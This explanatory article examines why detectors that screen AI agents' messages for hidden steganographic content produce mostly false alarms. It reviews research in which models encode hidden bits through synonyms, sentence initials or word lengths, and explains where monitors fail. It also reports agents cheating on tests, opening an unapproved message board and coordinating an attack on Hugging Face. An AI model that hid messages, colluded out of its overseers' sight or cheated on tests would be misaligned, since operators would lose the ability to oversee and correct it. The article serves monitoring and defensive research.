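# False alarms and base rates when screening AI agents' messages for hidden content

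## What does it mean to screen agents' messages for hidden content?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that keeps track of a task over many steps, makes plans, and acts by calling software tools or writing to other agents. This roughly follows the definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026). Agents increasingly work together, and much of what they send each other is ordinary text, such as status updates, file requests and document summaries. Screening these messages for hidden content means running a detector over them to find any that look ordinary but conceal something only the intended receiver can read. Writing such messages is called steganography, and detecting them, usually without being able to read what they conceal, is called steganalysis.

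Steganography aims to conceal that a secret message exists, as *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains. Encryption conceals only what the message says, and anyone who intercepts it can see that it holds a secret. An operator can block obvious ciphertext on sight, so two agents with something to conceal from the operator would need steganography.

### The prisoners' problem

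Academic work on the subject goes back to a puzzle that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read them and they seem innocent to him, so the prisoners have to hide the plan inside letters that pass his inspection. Anderson and Petitcolas add an assumption from cryptography that the warden knows the general method and the prisoners' safety depends on a secret key they already share. The puzzle came from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities, and each had to make sure that the other's equipment could not secretly transmit more than the treaty allowed.

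A passive warden only reads the messages he carries, while an active one changes them, as wartime and postal censors did. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", so the choice of word had evidently meant something to him or her.

The same trick works between language models. Suppose two agents share a convention for status updates in which "finished" stands for 0 and "completed" for 1, and later in the sentence "soon" stands for 0 and "shortly" for 1. The update "I have completed the report and will send it soon" then carries the bits 1 and 0, enough to pick one of four options. The update may be entirely true, and a reader who doesn't know the convention finds nothing odd. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested a channel of this kind, in which the receiver has to know both the codebook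 and which words in the text count. The text also has to contain words with suitable synonyms, and some replies in their collection had none.

### What language models can do

The phrase "secret collusion" comes from *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), where it means that agents coordinate against the intentions of the system's designer and use steganography to hide it. The researchers argue that this might happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose an agent's objective is the sum of a goal (say, portfolio returns) and a penalty for breaking rules. If coordination improves the goal, and the penalty applies only when a monitor notices, hidden coordination scores higher than either honest work or open collusion, so an optimiser may drift towards it.

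Models at the time were not very good at exchanging hidden messages. GPT-4 agreed with a copy of itself on a simple encoding scheme about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16% of the time. In group tests, it got a concealed message past an overseer in about 26% of attempts. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security would probably contain the risk for the moment. Also in 2024, *Steganography in Large Language Models* reported that steganographic collusion can arise indirectly, from optimisation pressure.

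Later results are more uneven. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 34 models could answer an everyday question while encoding a sequence of digits in the first letters of their sentences, using a given key. Claude Opus 4.5 got the whole sequence right in 54% of trials at four digits, and in every trial at eight digits when the sequence consisted of single-digit numbers. No model got a sequence of 16 digits or more entirely right. A second model acting as monitor did not detect the encoding. But when the models were asked to solve a separate problem within the hidden text, none succeeded more than 11% of the time on any type of problem, and most success rates were zero. Hiding a short message and reasoning in hidden text are evidently different skills, at least for these models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

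In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined the writing and reading of hidden messages separately, using 7,200 texts from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 168 texts, a fixed procedure could extract the message but the receiving model failed to. Counting only successful deliveries therefore undercounts texts with hidden content. In 706 texts, the message was in a pattern that the instructions had not spelled out, which complicates detection. In one such pattern, words with an even number of letters stood for 0 and words with an odd number for 1. The analysis is exploratory because Tailor and colleagues found some of these patterns by studying the texts first, but the same procedures produced no matches in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 675 of the 706 texts. It was also by far the best reader of the word-length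 pattern. Of 158 texts that used it, Gemini decoded all but one, while GPT-5.4-mini managed 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 just one. A monitor built on one model may therefore fail to read messages that another model reads easily.

The most striking result comes from *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents were told to keep a finding confidential and were given no code. Over repeated rounds, they learned to convey the finding with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, while some other models stayed near chance. All of this is evidence that some agents can pass hidden content in the laboratory when they are instructed to hide something or rewarded for getting it across. It doesn't show how often deployed agents do so.

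### Two problems that a message detector does not address

Agents can also coordinate in the open, on a channel that nobody watches. In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents organised the attack on a shared "message board" that no one had approved. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to the summary by Greenblatt (2026). Steganalysis of the approved channels would not have found the board. The remedy here is to find the channel and then close or log it.

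Agents can also collude without sending messages. Motwani and colleagues cite experiments by Calvano and co-authors in which simple pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to collude without any channel for explicit communication. Language-model agents that set prices have done much the same. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) examined environments where collusion arose without instructions. In one of them, agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. A transcript without such words could still contain a concealed signal, but when agents only respond to each other's prices, there is no hidden text to detect, and the evidence is in the prices or inside the models.

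### From traffic to action

On a hypothetical platform, agents exchange 10 million messages a day, in 500,000 conversations of 20 messages each. A detector gives each message a suspicion score, and any score above a threshold set by the operator raises an alarm. Alarms go to a reviewer, who dismisses the case, gathers more evidence or acts, for instance by holding the message back or pausing the agents. The platform has enough staff to review 500 alarms a day.

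Some systems act on flagged messages without a reviewer. Dimgba and Williams had software rewrite each flagged reply automatically, as an active warden would. When the software rewrote every reply, it prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages encoded in synonyms. When it rewrote only replies that scored above a threshold chosen to limit false alarms, it prevented full recovery of only one, because the detector seldom triggered a rewrite. A more sensitive threshold disrupted more hidden messages but also caused the software to alter 35 of 104 clean replies.

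Detectors differ in what they read, and the operator's position decides what is available.

- **The text.** The detector in Dimgba and Williams uses 17 features, many of which measure how probable the words of a reply are according to two other language models. Anyone who carries or receives the message can compute such statistics.
- **The record around the text.** This covers when an agent sent a message, which tools it called before and after, and what the receiver did next. Whoever runs the environment in which the agents work can log all of it. An outside company that merely receives a message cannot.
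- **The activations.** These are the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads and writes. A small classifier, known as a probe, can learn to pick out patterns in them. Only someone who runs the model has access, so a business that rents a model over the internet normally gets the text and nothing else. When the two agents run on models from different companies, neither company can probe both. Rose and colleagues worked with four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

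Motwani and colleagues similarly distinguish a monitor that can read every channel from a stronger one that can also inspect each agent's internal state and simulate its behaviour.

Text statistics have a weakness that bears on everything else. Classical steganalysis compares a suspect message with a known sample of clean ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that for language models this is circular, because to assemble a clean sample one must already know which texts are clean. Normal output also varies a good deal from model to model. They propose to watch the receiver's behaviour instead. Give the same message to the receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code, and measure how much the message improves each one's performance on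 some task. The difference is the steganographic gap:

gap = (receiver's gain from the message) − (sentinel's gain from the message)

If a message raises the receiver's success rate at a programming task by 30 percentage points and the sentinel's by 5, the gap is 25 points, and the message probably contained something the sentinel could not use. This comparison can detect hidden content even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. It requires a task on which the hidden information makes a measurable difference, and a sentinel comparable to the receiver.

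### Two errors and one threshold

A detector can go wrong by raising an alarm on a clean item or by passing an item with hidden content. The false-alarm rate, written α, is the share of clean items that raise an alarm. Recall, written β, is the share of items with hidden content that do so. (Many statistics texts, and Rose and colleagues, use β for the share missed, which makes recall 1 − β.) With a threshold *t*,

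α = P(score > *t* | clean) and β = P(score > *t* | hidden content).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 clean messages and 200 with hidden content, and the detector flags 10 of the clean messages and 120 of the others. Then the false alarm rate α is 1% and the detection rate β is 60%. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but cannot increase either. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, called the operating point. Neither rate depends on how common hidden messages are in real traffic, but the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on it.

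The best possible score for a text *x* is the ratio *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₁(*x*) is the probability of *x* among messages with hidden content and *p*₀(*x*) is its probability among clean messages. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging messages with this ratio gives the highest recall at any chosen false-alarm rate. In practice an operator knows neither distribution well, and different encodings have different *p*₁. Some cryptographic constructions leave the distribution of texts exactly as it was, so the ratio is 1 for every message. Recall then equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and detection from text does no better than chance. GPT-4 could not hide content this way unaided, but Rippin and co-authors, in 2026 work cited by Rose and colleagues, found that models with a coding environment and suitable shared resources can implement secure steganography.

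Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen message with hidden content scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms for an operator screening millions of messages. For example, a detector that scores every hidden message above 99% of clean messages and below the remaining 1% has an AUROC of 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch a hidden message also flags 1% of clean messages, so if the operator can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand clean messages, the detector's recall is zero.

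### What counts as one item

So far the detector has scored single messages, but it could also score a conversation, everything an agent wrote in a week, or a whole group of agents. A few hidden bits spread over 20 messages may be undetectable in any one of them. But an alarm on a long conversation gives the reviewer more to read and less idea where to look.

The choice also changes what a false-alarm rate means, because a rate per message is not interchangeable with a rate per conversation. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean messages, and the operator treats a conversation as suspect when any of its 20 messages is flagged. If the errors are independent, the operator will treat about 18% of clean conversations as suspect (1 − 0.99²⁰). The true figure would probably be lower, since errors within a conversation are unlikely to be independent when the same agents are writing about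 the same subject.

In a group of agents, the operator also does not know who is colluding with whom. Rose and colleagues set the problem up as a test of "nobody colludes" against "at least one subgroup colludes". Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible subgroups of two or more, or 26 for five agents and 1,013 for ten. An alarm on the group can be correct without identifying the members responsible, so the reviewer still has to find them.

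## Why are most alarms false even when the detector is accurate?

Testers measure a detector's false-alarm rate and recall by running it on messages whose contents they already know. A reviewer of a flagged message wants to know how likely it is to carry hidden content. That probability also depends on the base rate, π, the share of all screened messages that carry hidden content.

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. To work it out, suppose that a detector screens *N* messages. Of these, π*N* carry hidden content, and the detector flags a share β of them, which makes πβ*N* true alarms. The other (1 − π)*N* messages are clean, and the detector flags a share α of them, which makes (1 − π)α*N* false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives

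precision = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

The *N* cancels out, so heavier traffic means more alarms to review but doesn't change the proportion that are true.

This is a case of Bayes' rule. It converts the probability of an alarm given hidden content, which a laboratory can measure, into the probability of hidden content given an alarm, which is what the reviewer needs. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

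posterior odds = prior odds × β/α.

The prior odds, π/(1 − π), are the odds that a message carries hidden content before anyone runs the detector. The posterior odds are the odds after the detector raises an alarm. With a recall β of 90% and a false-alarm rate α of 1%, β/α is 90, so an alarm makes the odds 90 times higher. If the prior odds were tiny, the posterior odds may still be small.

### A day on the example platform

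Suppose that five of the day's 500,000 conversations on the invented platform carry hidden content, in all 20 messages of each conversation. Then 100 of the day's 10 million messages carry hidden content, a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of the 100 messages with hidden content. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 clean messages. Only 90 of the day's 100,089 alarms are therefore true, a precision of about 0.09%. The odds form gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99,999 by 90, the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate, gives odds of about 1 to 1,111 that an alarm is true.

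The platform's staff would need 200 days to review these alarms at 500 a day. If they picked each day's 500 at random, they would come across a true alarm about every other day, and they would still have to recognise it.

A single alarm is very weak grounds for accusing anyone, but the detector is still useful. The 1% of traffic it flagged contains 90% of the hidden messages. The messages it passed are also safer than unscreened traffic, since only 10 of the 9.9 million, or about one in a million, carry hidden content.

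For half the alarms to be true, β/α would have to be 99,999 to offset the prior odds of 1 to 99,999. If recall stayed at 90%, the false-alarm rate would need to be about nine in a million. The table shows how precision changes as the false-alarm rate falls toward that level.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
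| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.0009% | about 90 | 90 | 50% |

These figures are optimistic because recall usually falls as the operator raises the threshold. Improving recall would hardly raise precision. A detector that caught all 100 hidden messages at a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a precision of 0.1% instead of 0.09%. The false-alarm rate has much more room to improve than recall, since it can in principle fall by a factor of a thousand or more.

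### Why accuracy and AUROC conceal the problem

Accuracy is the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly. The detector on the example platform is 99% accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate, because only 100 of the 10 million messages carry hidden content. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) rejects accuracy as a measure for detecting network attacks. He argues that correctly passing a harmless item has no value to the defender, yet counts as much towards accuracy as catching an attack.

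Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of clean items correctly passed, removes the advantage of a program that never raises an alarm, but it would be 94.5% for the platform's detector whether hidden messages were common or rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, warns that even balanced accuracy can overstate a detector's usefulness, because a low false-alarm rate can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

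The AUROC compares a random item with hidden content to a random clean one, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with two medical cohorts. Both contain the same 100 positive cases, but the first has 100 negative cases and the second has 1,900, with scores drawn from the same distribution. The ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate, is the same for both, but average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, drops from 0.918 in the first cohort to 0.463 in the second.

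Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors for AI agents that an attacker has diverted by planting instructions in, say, an email or a web page. They ran one published monitor, AlignmentCheck, on two language models and tested both versions on the same recorded agent runs. The AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But under the monitor's own decision rule, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of clean runs and the Claude version 3.8%, with similar recall. If 2% of runs were hijacked, 9.6% of the runs flagged by the Llama version would actually be hijacked, compared with 32% for the Claude version.

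Precision can be misleading when measured on a test set with many positive cases. The platform's detector would have a precision of 98.9% in a test with equal numbers of clean messages and messages with hidden content. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the items in tests that also included clean ones. None of the evaluations varied that share.

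*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows how far precision, the share of alarms that are correct, can fall when the thing being detected is rare. Its detectors flag agents that fail at their tasks, and their precision was between 0.97 and 0.99 in a pooled test where 144 of the 165 runs were failures. The paper then recalculates precision for more realistic failure rates, using a detector with a recall of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% failed.

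An evaluation can address this by reporting recall and the false-alarm rate, then calculating precision at a plausible base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, does this using the formula above, which it calls Precision@π.

### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusion

Security researchers studied this problem long before there were AI agents to monitor. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can do. He expanded the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a result by the test's error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy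 people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a few dozen users, whose security logs record a million entries a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, so 20 entries in a million belong to an intrusion. This base rate of 2 in 100,000 is twice the example platform's. He then treated every ten entries as one "event", which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

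At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, this installation would have about one false alarm a day. With perfect recall, the detector would also raise two true alarms a day, for a precision of 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision would be about 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector would raise 100 false alarms a day, and even perfect recall would give a precision of about 2%. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector would need a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 100,000 events.

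One security officer might have time to check 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson worried that nobody would bother if 98 of them were false. He thought most operators would stop trusting a system even if only half its alarms were false, and he mentioned old security lore that burglars should attack an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. His view of how operators would react is the least certain part of his argument, because he had no experiments on computer security and relied on studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships.

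In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even detectors built to recognise known kinds of misuse could reach the required false-alarm rate while catching at least half of intrusions. A year later he compared published test results with his target and became less sure of this. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, but three came close. He was cautious about those three, partly because one result came from a test in which detectors did much worse on new attacks. He also suspected that the harmless traffic in that test was too uniform to cause many false alarms.

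Erbacher revisited the question two decades later, using the traffic of a large network. He assumed 2.5 terabytes of incoming data a day, a figure from 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of packets cause a false alarm, a rate he thought might be too optimistic, analysts would face about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, nearly 37,000 analysts would have to be on duty at once. The result is absurd, as he intended, but it also depends on the assumption that analysts would examine every flagged packet separately.

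### The same arithmetic for hidden messages

*Cover-aware Steganalysis* (Bunzel, Steinebach and Liu, 2021) gives a similar example for messages hidden in images. An investigator searches a suspect's computer, where one image in a thousand conceals a message. The hypothetical detector catches 95% of those images and wrongly flags 5% of the others. For every thousand images, the investigator gets about 50 alarms, of which one is true. On the example platform, where hidden messages are a hundred times rarer, the same error rates would produce about 500,000 false alarms a day and 95 true ones.

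In *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* (2019), Steinebach, Liu and Ester considered a detector they called "almost perfect", with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. If one image in a thousand contained a hidden message, they expected about nine false alarms before the first true one. They also complained that published error rates usually come from test sets with equal numbers of clean images and images with hidden messages, and that researchers paid too little attention to false alarms.

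Their own test of a real detector went much worse. They hid a short message (a name, a place and a time) in each of 100 small images. The detector flagged 26 of these and 27 of 100 clean images. Since β/α is then about 1, an alarm leaves the odds that an image contains a message almost unchanged. The base-rate argument assumes a detector that is good by laboratory standards, but for short messages the detector may be too inaccurate for the base rate to matter.

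### What the argument depends on

This doesn't prove that screening must fail. The arithmetic is certain, but its result applies only to a given base rate, a given choice of what to count as one item, and a reviewer who judges each alarm separately.

The five conversations on the example platform are an assumption, and a real operator would have to estimate the base rate. *FADRW* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden messages in social media posts, says that hidden messages often make up less than 1% of all messages. Precision varies widely within that range. At exactly 1%, the platform's detector would have a precision of 48%, which a reviewer could work with. If there were 10 hidden messages a day instead of 100, its precision would be 0.009%.

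An operator can also change the base rate by choosing what to screen. Suppose a tip-off narrows the search to 500 conversations, including three of the five with hidden content. The detector now screens 10,000 messages, 60 of which carry hidden content. It raises 54 true alarms and about 99 false ones, so precision is 35% with the same detector and threshold. However, it does not screen the other two conversations with hidden content.

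The false-alarm rate can also change, because it is an average over many kinds of clean traffic. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary clean runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. With 2% of runs hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the clean runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. An operator who knows the base rate but has tested the detector only on easy clean messages will therefore still overestimate its precision.

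Changing the item that the detector scores has less predictable effects. If it scored whole conversations with the same 90% recall and 1% false-alarm rate, there would be about 5,000 false alarms a day instead of 100,000, and staff could review a day's alarms in ten days. Precision would still be 0.09%, because five of the 500,000 conversations contain hidden messages, which is also a base rate of 1 in 100,000. If the same 100 hidden messages were spread over 100 conversations, the base rate per conversation would be 1 in 5,000 and precision would rise to 1.8%.

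But those error rates may be different for whole conversations than for single messages. If one flagged message makes a whole conversation suspect, and errors are independent, the detector would flag about 18% of clean conversations, or about 91,000 false alarms a day. It would almost certainly catch all five conversations with hidden content, but β/α would fall from 90 to about 5.5. A detector that weighs all 20 messages together might do far better.

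Axelsson acknowledged that his choice of ten log entries per event was somewhat arbitrary and called the unit of analysis a problem for future work. For agents, the right unit may be larger than a conversation. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) addresses groups of agents that, for example, rig a procurement auction while each agent looks innocent on its own. Counting individual messages or agents, however carefully, would not reveal this collusion.

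The assumption that reviewers judge alarms one at a time is probably the weakest. On the example platform, a conversation with hidden content would set off about 18 alarms on average, while a clean one would set off 0.2. A reviewer who saw alarms grouped by conversation would therefore have much more evidence. Further checks can also add evidence. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, precision among messages flagged by both would be about 7.5%. A third such check would raise precision to 88% among messages flagged by all three. However, detectors that read the same text are unlikely to make independent mistakes, and each check would also miss some hidden messages.

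Many alarms may also be duplicates or quick to dismiss. Erbacher cites a survey of security executives at large companies in which 64% of alerts were redundant. He also notes that counting network sessions instead of packets makes the problem less severe. He is more sceptical of the common claim that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, because he writes that nobody has validated it.

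Some practitioners accept the false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a system for detecting attackers who misuse software already installed on a computer. It produced many more false alarms than its developers had expected, which they later attributed to the base rate. They still argued against lowering the false-alarm rate further, because the system would then miss more attacks, and preferred to have analysts sift through the alarms. That is sensible as long as there are enough analysts. But on the example platform, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and each alarm reviewed separately, staff would never open 99.5% of the alarms, including nearly all the true ones.

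## How rare are hidden messages between agents, and can the rate be measured?

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of deployed AI agents passing each other hidden messages. The example platform's base rate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore a guess, with no field data to check it against. The true rate could still be well above zero, because ordinary readers don't notice a hidden message that works. People have been hiding messages in images for decades, and nobody knows how often that happens either. *StegoAppDB* (2019), which describes a collection of images for testing forensic tools, says its creators knew of no published study of how many people use steganography.

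### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of agents communicating without permission is the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could create directories in the cache of Artifactory, a software repository they could all access, and used the directory names as messages.

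One agent posted a request for help on the evening of July 8. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Nobody was monitoring this channel, but the investigation doesn't show that the agents used steganography on it. They wrote in a readable shorthand, and the first request was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Wijk and colleagues think the agents began messages with "zz" because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so these names appeared first, where they were easy to see. The agents split files into pieces and generally wrote them in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can decode.

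The investigation doesn't rule out steganography either. Its searches for agents trying to evade human detection found only rare, weak examples, but Wijk and colleagues warn that they could have missed stronger ones. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They were not confident they would have noticed if it had misled them.

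The incident suggests that cases may come in clusters. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, working on similar tasks in the same environment, so a trick that worked for one was likely to work for hundreds, and the board let the others copy it. OpenAI researchers said that the models involved had been setting up improvised boards since at least May.

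When hidden messages cluster, the average base rate is a poor estimate of the rate on any particular day. Suppose the example platform had no hidden messages on 364 days of the year and 36,500 on the remaining day, which still averages 100 a day. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, every alarm on the quiet days would be false, but about 25% of those on the busy day would be true. The number of alarms would also rise by about a third that day, which an operator might notice before anyone had confirmed a hidden message.

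Known cases are probably an undercount. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds consisted of only a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The volunteer who began the search had his own agent look for odd names and phrases that the other agents reused. This method works for readable posts but would miss messages that look like everyone else's, which are the cases that matter here.

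### Why experiments don't give the rate

In most experiments, researchers tell the agents to hide something. For example, in a study by the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship, reported in Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages in images and let it choose the method. In one night scene, the height of each star stood for a letter. A separate copy of the model recovered 39 of the messages (78%) without knowing the method, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 (88%). Every image contained a message because the researchers had asked for one, and they stressed that the results don't show models starting to communicate secretly of their own accord.

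The same caution applies to the blackjack games in which Rose and colleagues tested their detectors. One agent counted cards and signalled to another how much to bet. Clubic's *Ces IA ont inventé un code secret pour tricher au blackjack* reports that the researchers told the agents to cooperate in secret and gave them a private channel for agreeing on a new code before each session. In one session, an enthusiastic remark about the dealer's luck meant "bet $250". The agents invented the code, but the researchers decided that they would use one.

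Training experiments come somewhat closer to spontaneous behaviour. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues studied whether steganographic collusion can emerge in language models. Rose and colleagues cite this work as evidence that simple forms can arise from badly specified training incentives without an explicit instruction. That makes it more plausible that some deployed agents would do this, but it doesn't give a rate, since the researchers chose the incentives. In *Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention*, Liu trained a model to hide a single bit in its reasoning and read it back, and describes the set-up as a constructed precursor rather than a deployed agent.

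An experiment can measure how often agents succeed when they try to hide a message, but the base rate depends on how often they try. The example platform's rate would result if agents had something to hide in one in 1,000 conversations and hid it in their messages in 1% of those. Nobody has measured either fraction.

### The search of two million images

The closest precedent for measuring the rate in real traffic is a search for hidden messages in images. After newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites, Provos and Honeyman downloaded more than two million images linked to eBay auctions and scanned them with a detector called Stegdetect (*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, 2001).

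A JPEG file stores a picture as a list of whole numbers. The hiding programs that Stegdetect looks for overwrite the last binary digit of many of these numbers with the digits of the message. Values that differ only in that digit, such as 2 and 3, normally occur with different frequencies. An encrypted message has about as many zeros as ones, so writing it into the file makes the two frequencies more alike. Stegdetect tests whether the frequencies are suspiciously close.

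Provos and Honeyman's scan flagged about 17,000 images, or 0.85% of those scanned, though their paper elsewhere puts the share at over 1%. About 15,000 of the alarms were for JPHide, a program that encrypts the message with a password. Provos and Honeyman cited Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy and expected most of the alarms to be false. To check, they used about 60 computers to try passwords from a dictionary. They also planted images with known passwords to test that the computers were working. The attack found those passwords but no genuine hidden messages.

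Provos and Honeyman offered three possible explanations: hardly anyone used steganography on the internet, people used programs that Stegdetect could not detect, or they chose passwords that were not in the dictionary. They favoured the first, arguing that even if most users were careful, some would have picked a detectable program and a weak password. An earlier study had found nearly 25% of ordinary passwords vulnerable to guessing.

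Their figures allow a rough check of this argument. In their tests, Stegdetect missed between 15% and 60% of JPHide messages. If a quarter of the passwords were guessable, each JPHide message on eBay had a 10% to 21% chance of being found and confirmed. Even at 10%, the search would have had about a 95% chance of confirming at least one message if there had been 30. Since it found none, there were probably fewer than 30 among the two million images, or fewer than about 1 in 67,000.

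That result depends on the assumption about passwords, and people who go to the trouble of hiding a message may also choose better ones. If only 1% of the passwords were guessable, the limit would rise from 30 messages to about 750. The search also provides little evidence about other programs. Stegdetect could not detect the latest version of OutGuess, and Provos and Honeyman had no practical way to check alarms for an older version because too many wrong passwords appeared to fit. Finding nothing made heavy use of JPHide on eBay unlikely, but it did not establish the overall rate of hidden messages.

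### Estimating the rate from the number of alarms

An operator who knows a detector's error rates can estimate the base rate without confirming any messages. Let *f* be the share of all messages that the detector flags. It is made up of true alarms and false ones, so *f* = πβ + (1 − π)α. Solving for the base rate gives

π = (*f* − α) / (β − α).

The operator subtracts the alarms that clean traffic alone would produce, attributes the rest to hidden messages, and adjusts for those the detector misses.

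With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the example platform has 100,089 alarms a day. It would have 100,000 if all the traffic were clean, so the estimate of hidden messages depends on the 89 extra alarms. A relative error of 1% in the false-alarm rate changes the expected number of false alarms by 1,000, about eleven times that difference. An operator who assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.99% would estimate about 1,220 hidden messages a day instead of 100, and one who assumed 1.01% would get a negative number.

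Even if α were known exactly and errors were independent, the daily number of false alarms would also vary by chance, typically by about 315 in either direction. It would take about 50 days of data for the 89 extra alarms a day to be twice the random variation in the daily average. Collecting data for longer reduces this variation but doesn't correct a wrong value of α.

In practice, α can be wrong by far more than 1%. When Provos and Honeyman tested Stegdetect on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera, it raised no false alarms. If they had assumed α was also zero on eBay, the formula would have implied that 0.9% to 1.9% of the images there, or roughly 18,000 to 38,000, contained JPHide messages. They concluded instead that the detector made more mistakes on eBay, where many images were of much lower quality. In a follow-up described in LinuxSecurity's *Investigation of USENET Images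 for Steganography Detection Techniques*, the detector flagged about 2% of a million images from USENET, a network of discussion groups. This was more than twice the share flagged on eBay, but a different mix of images could explain the increase just as well as a difference in hidden messages.

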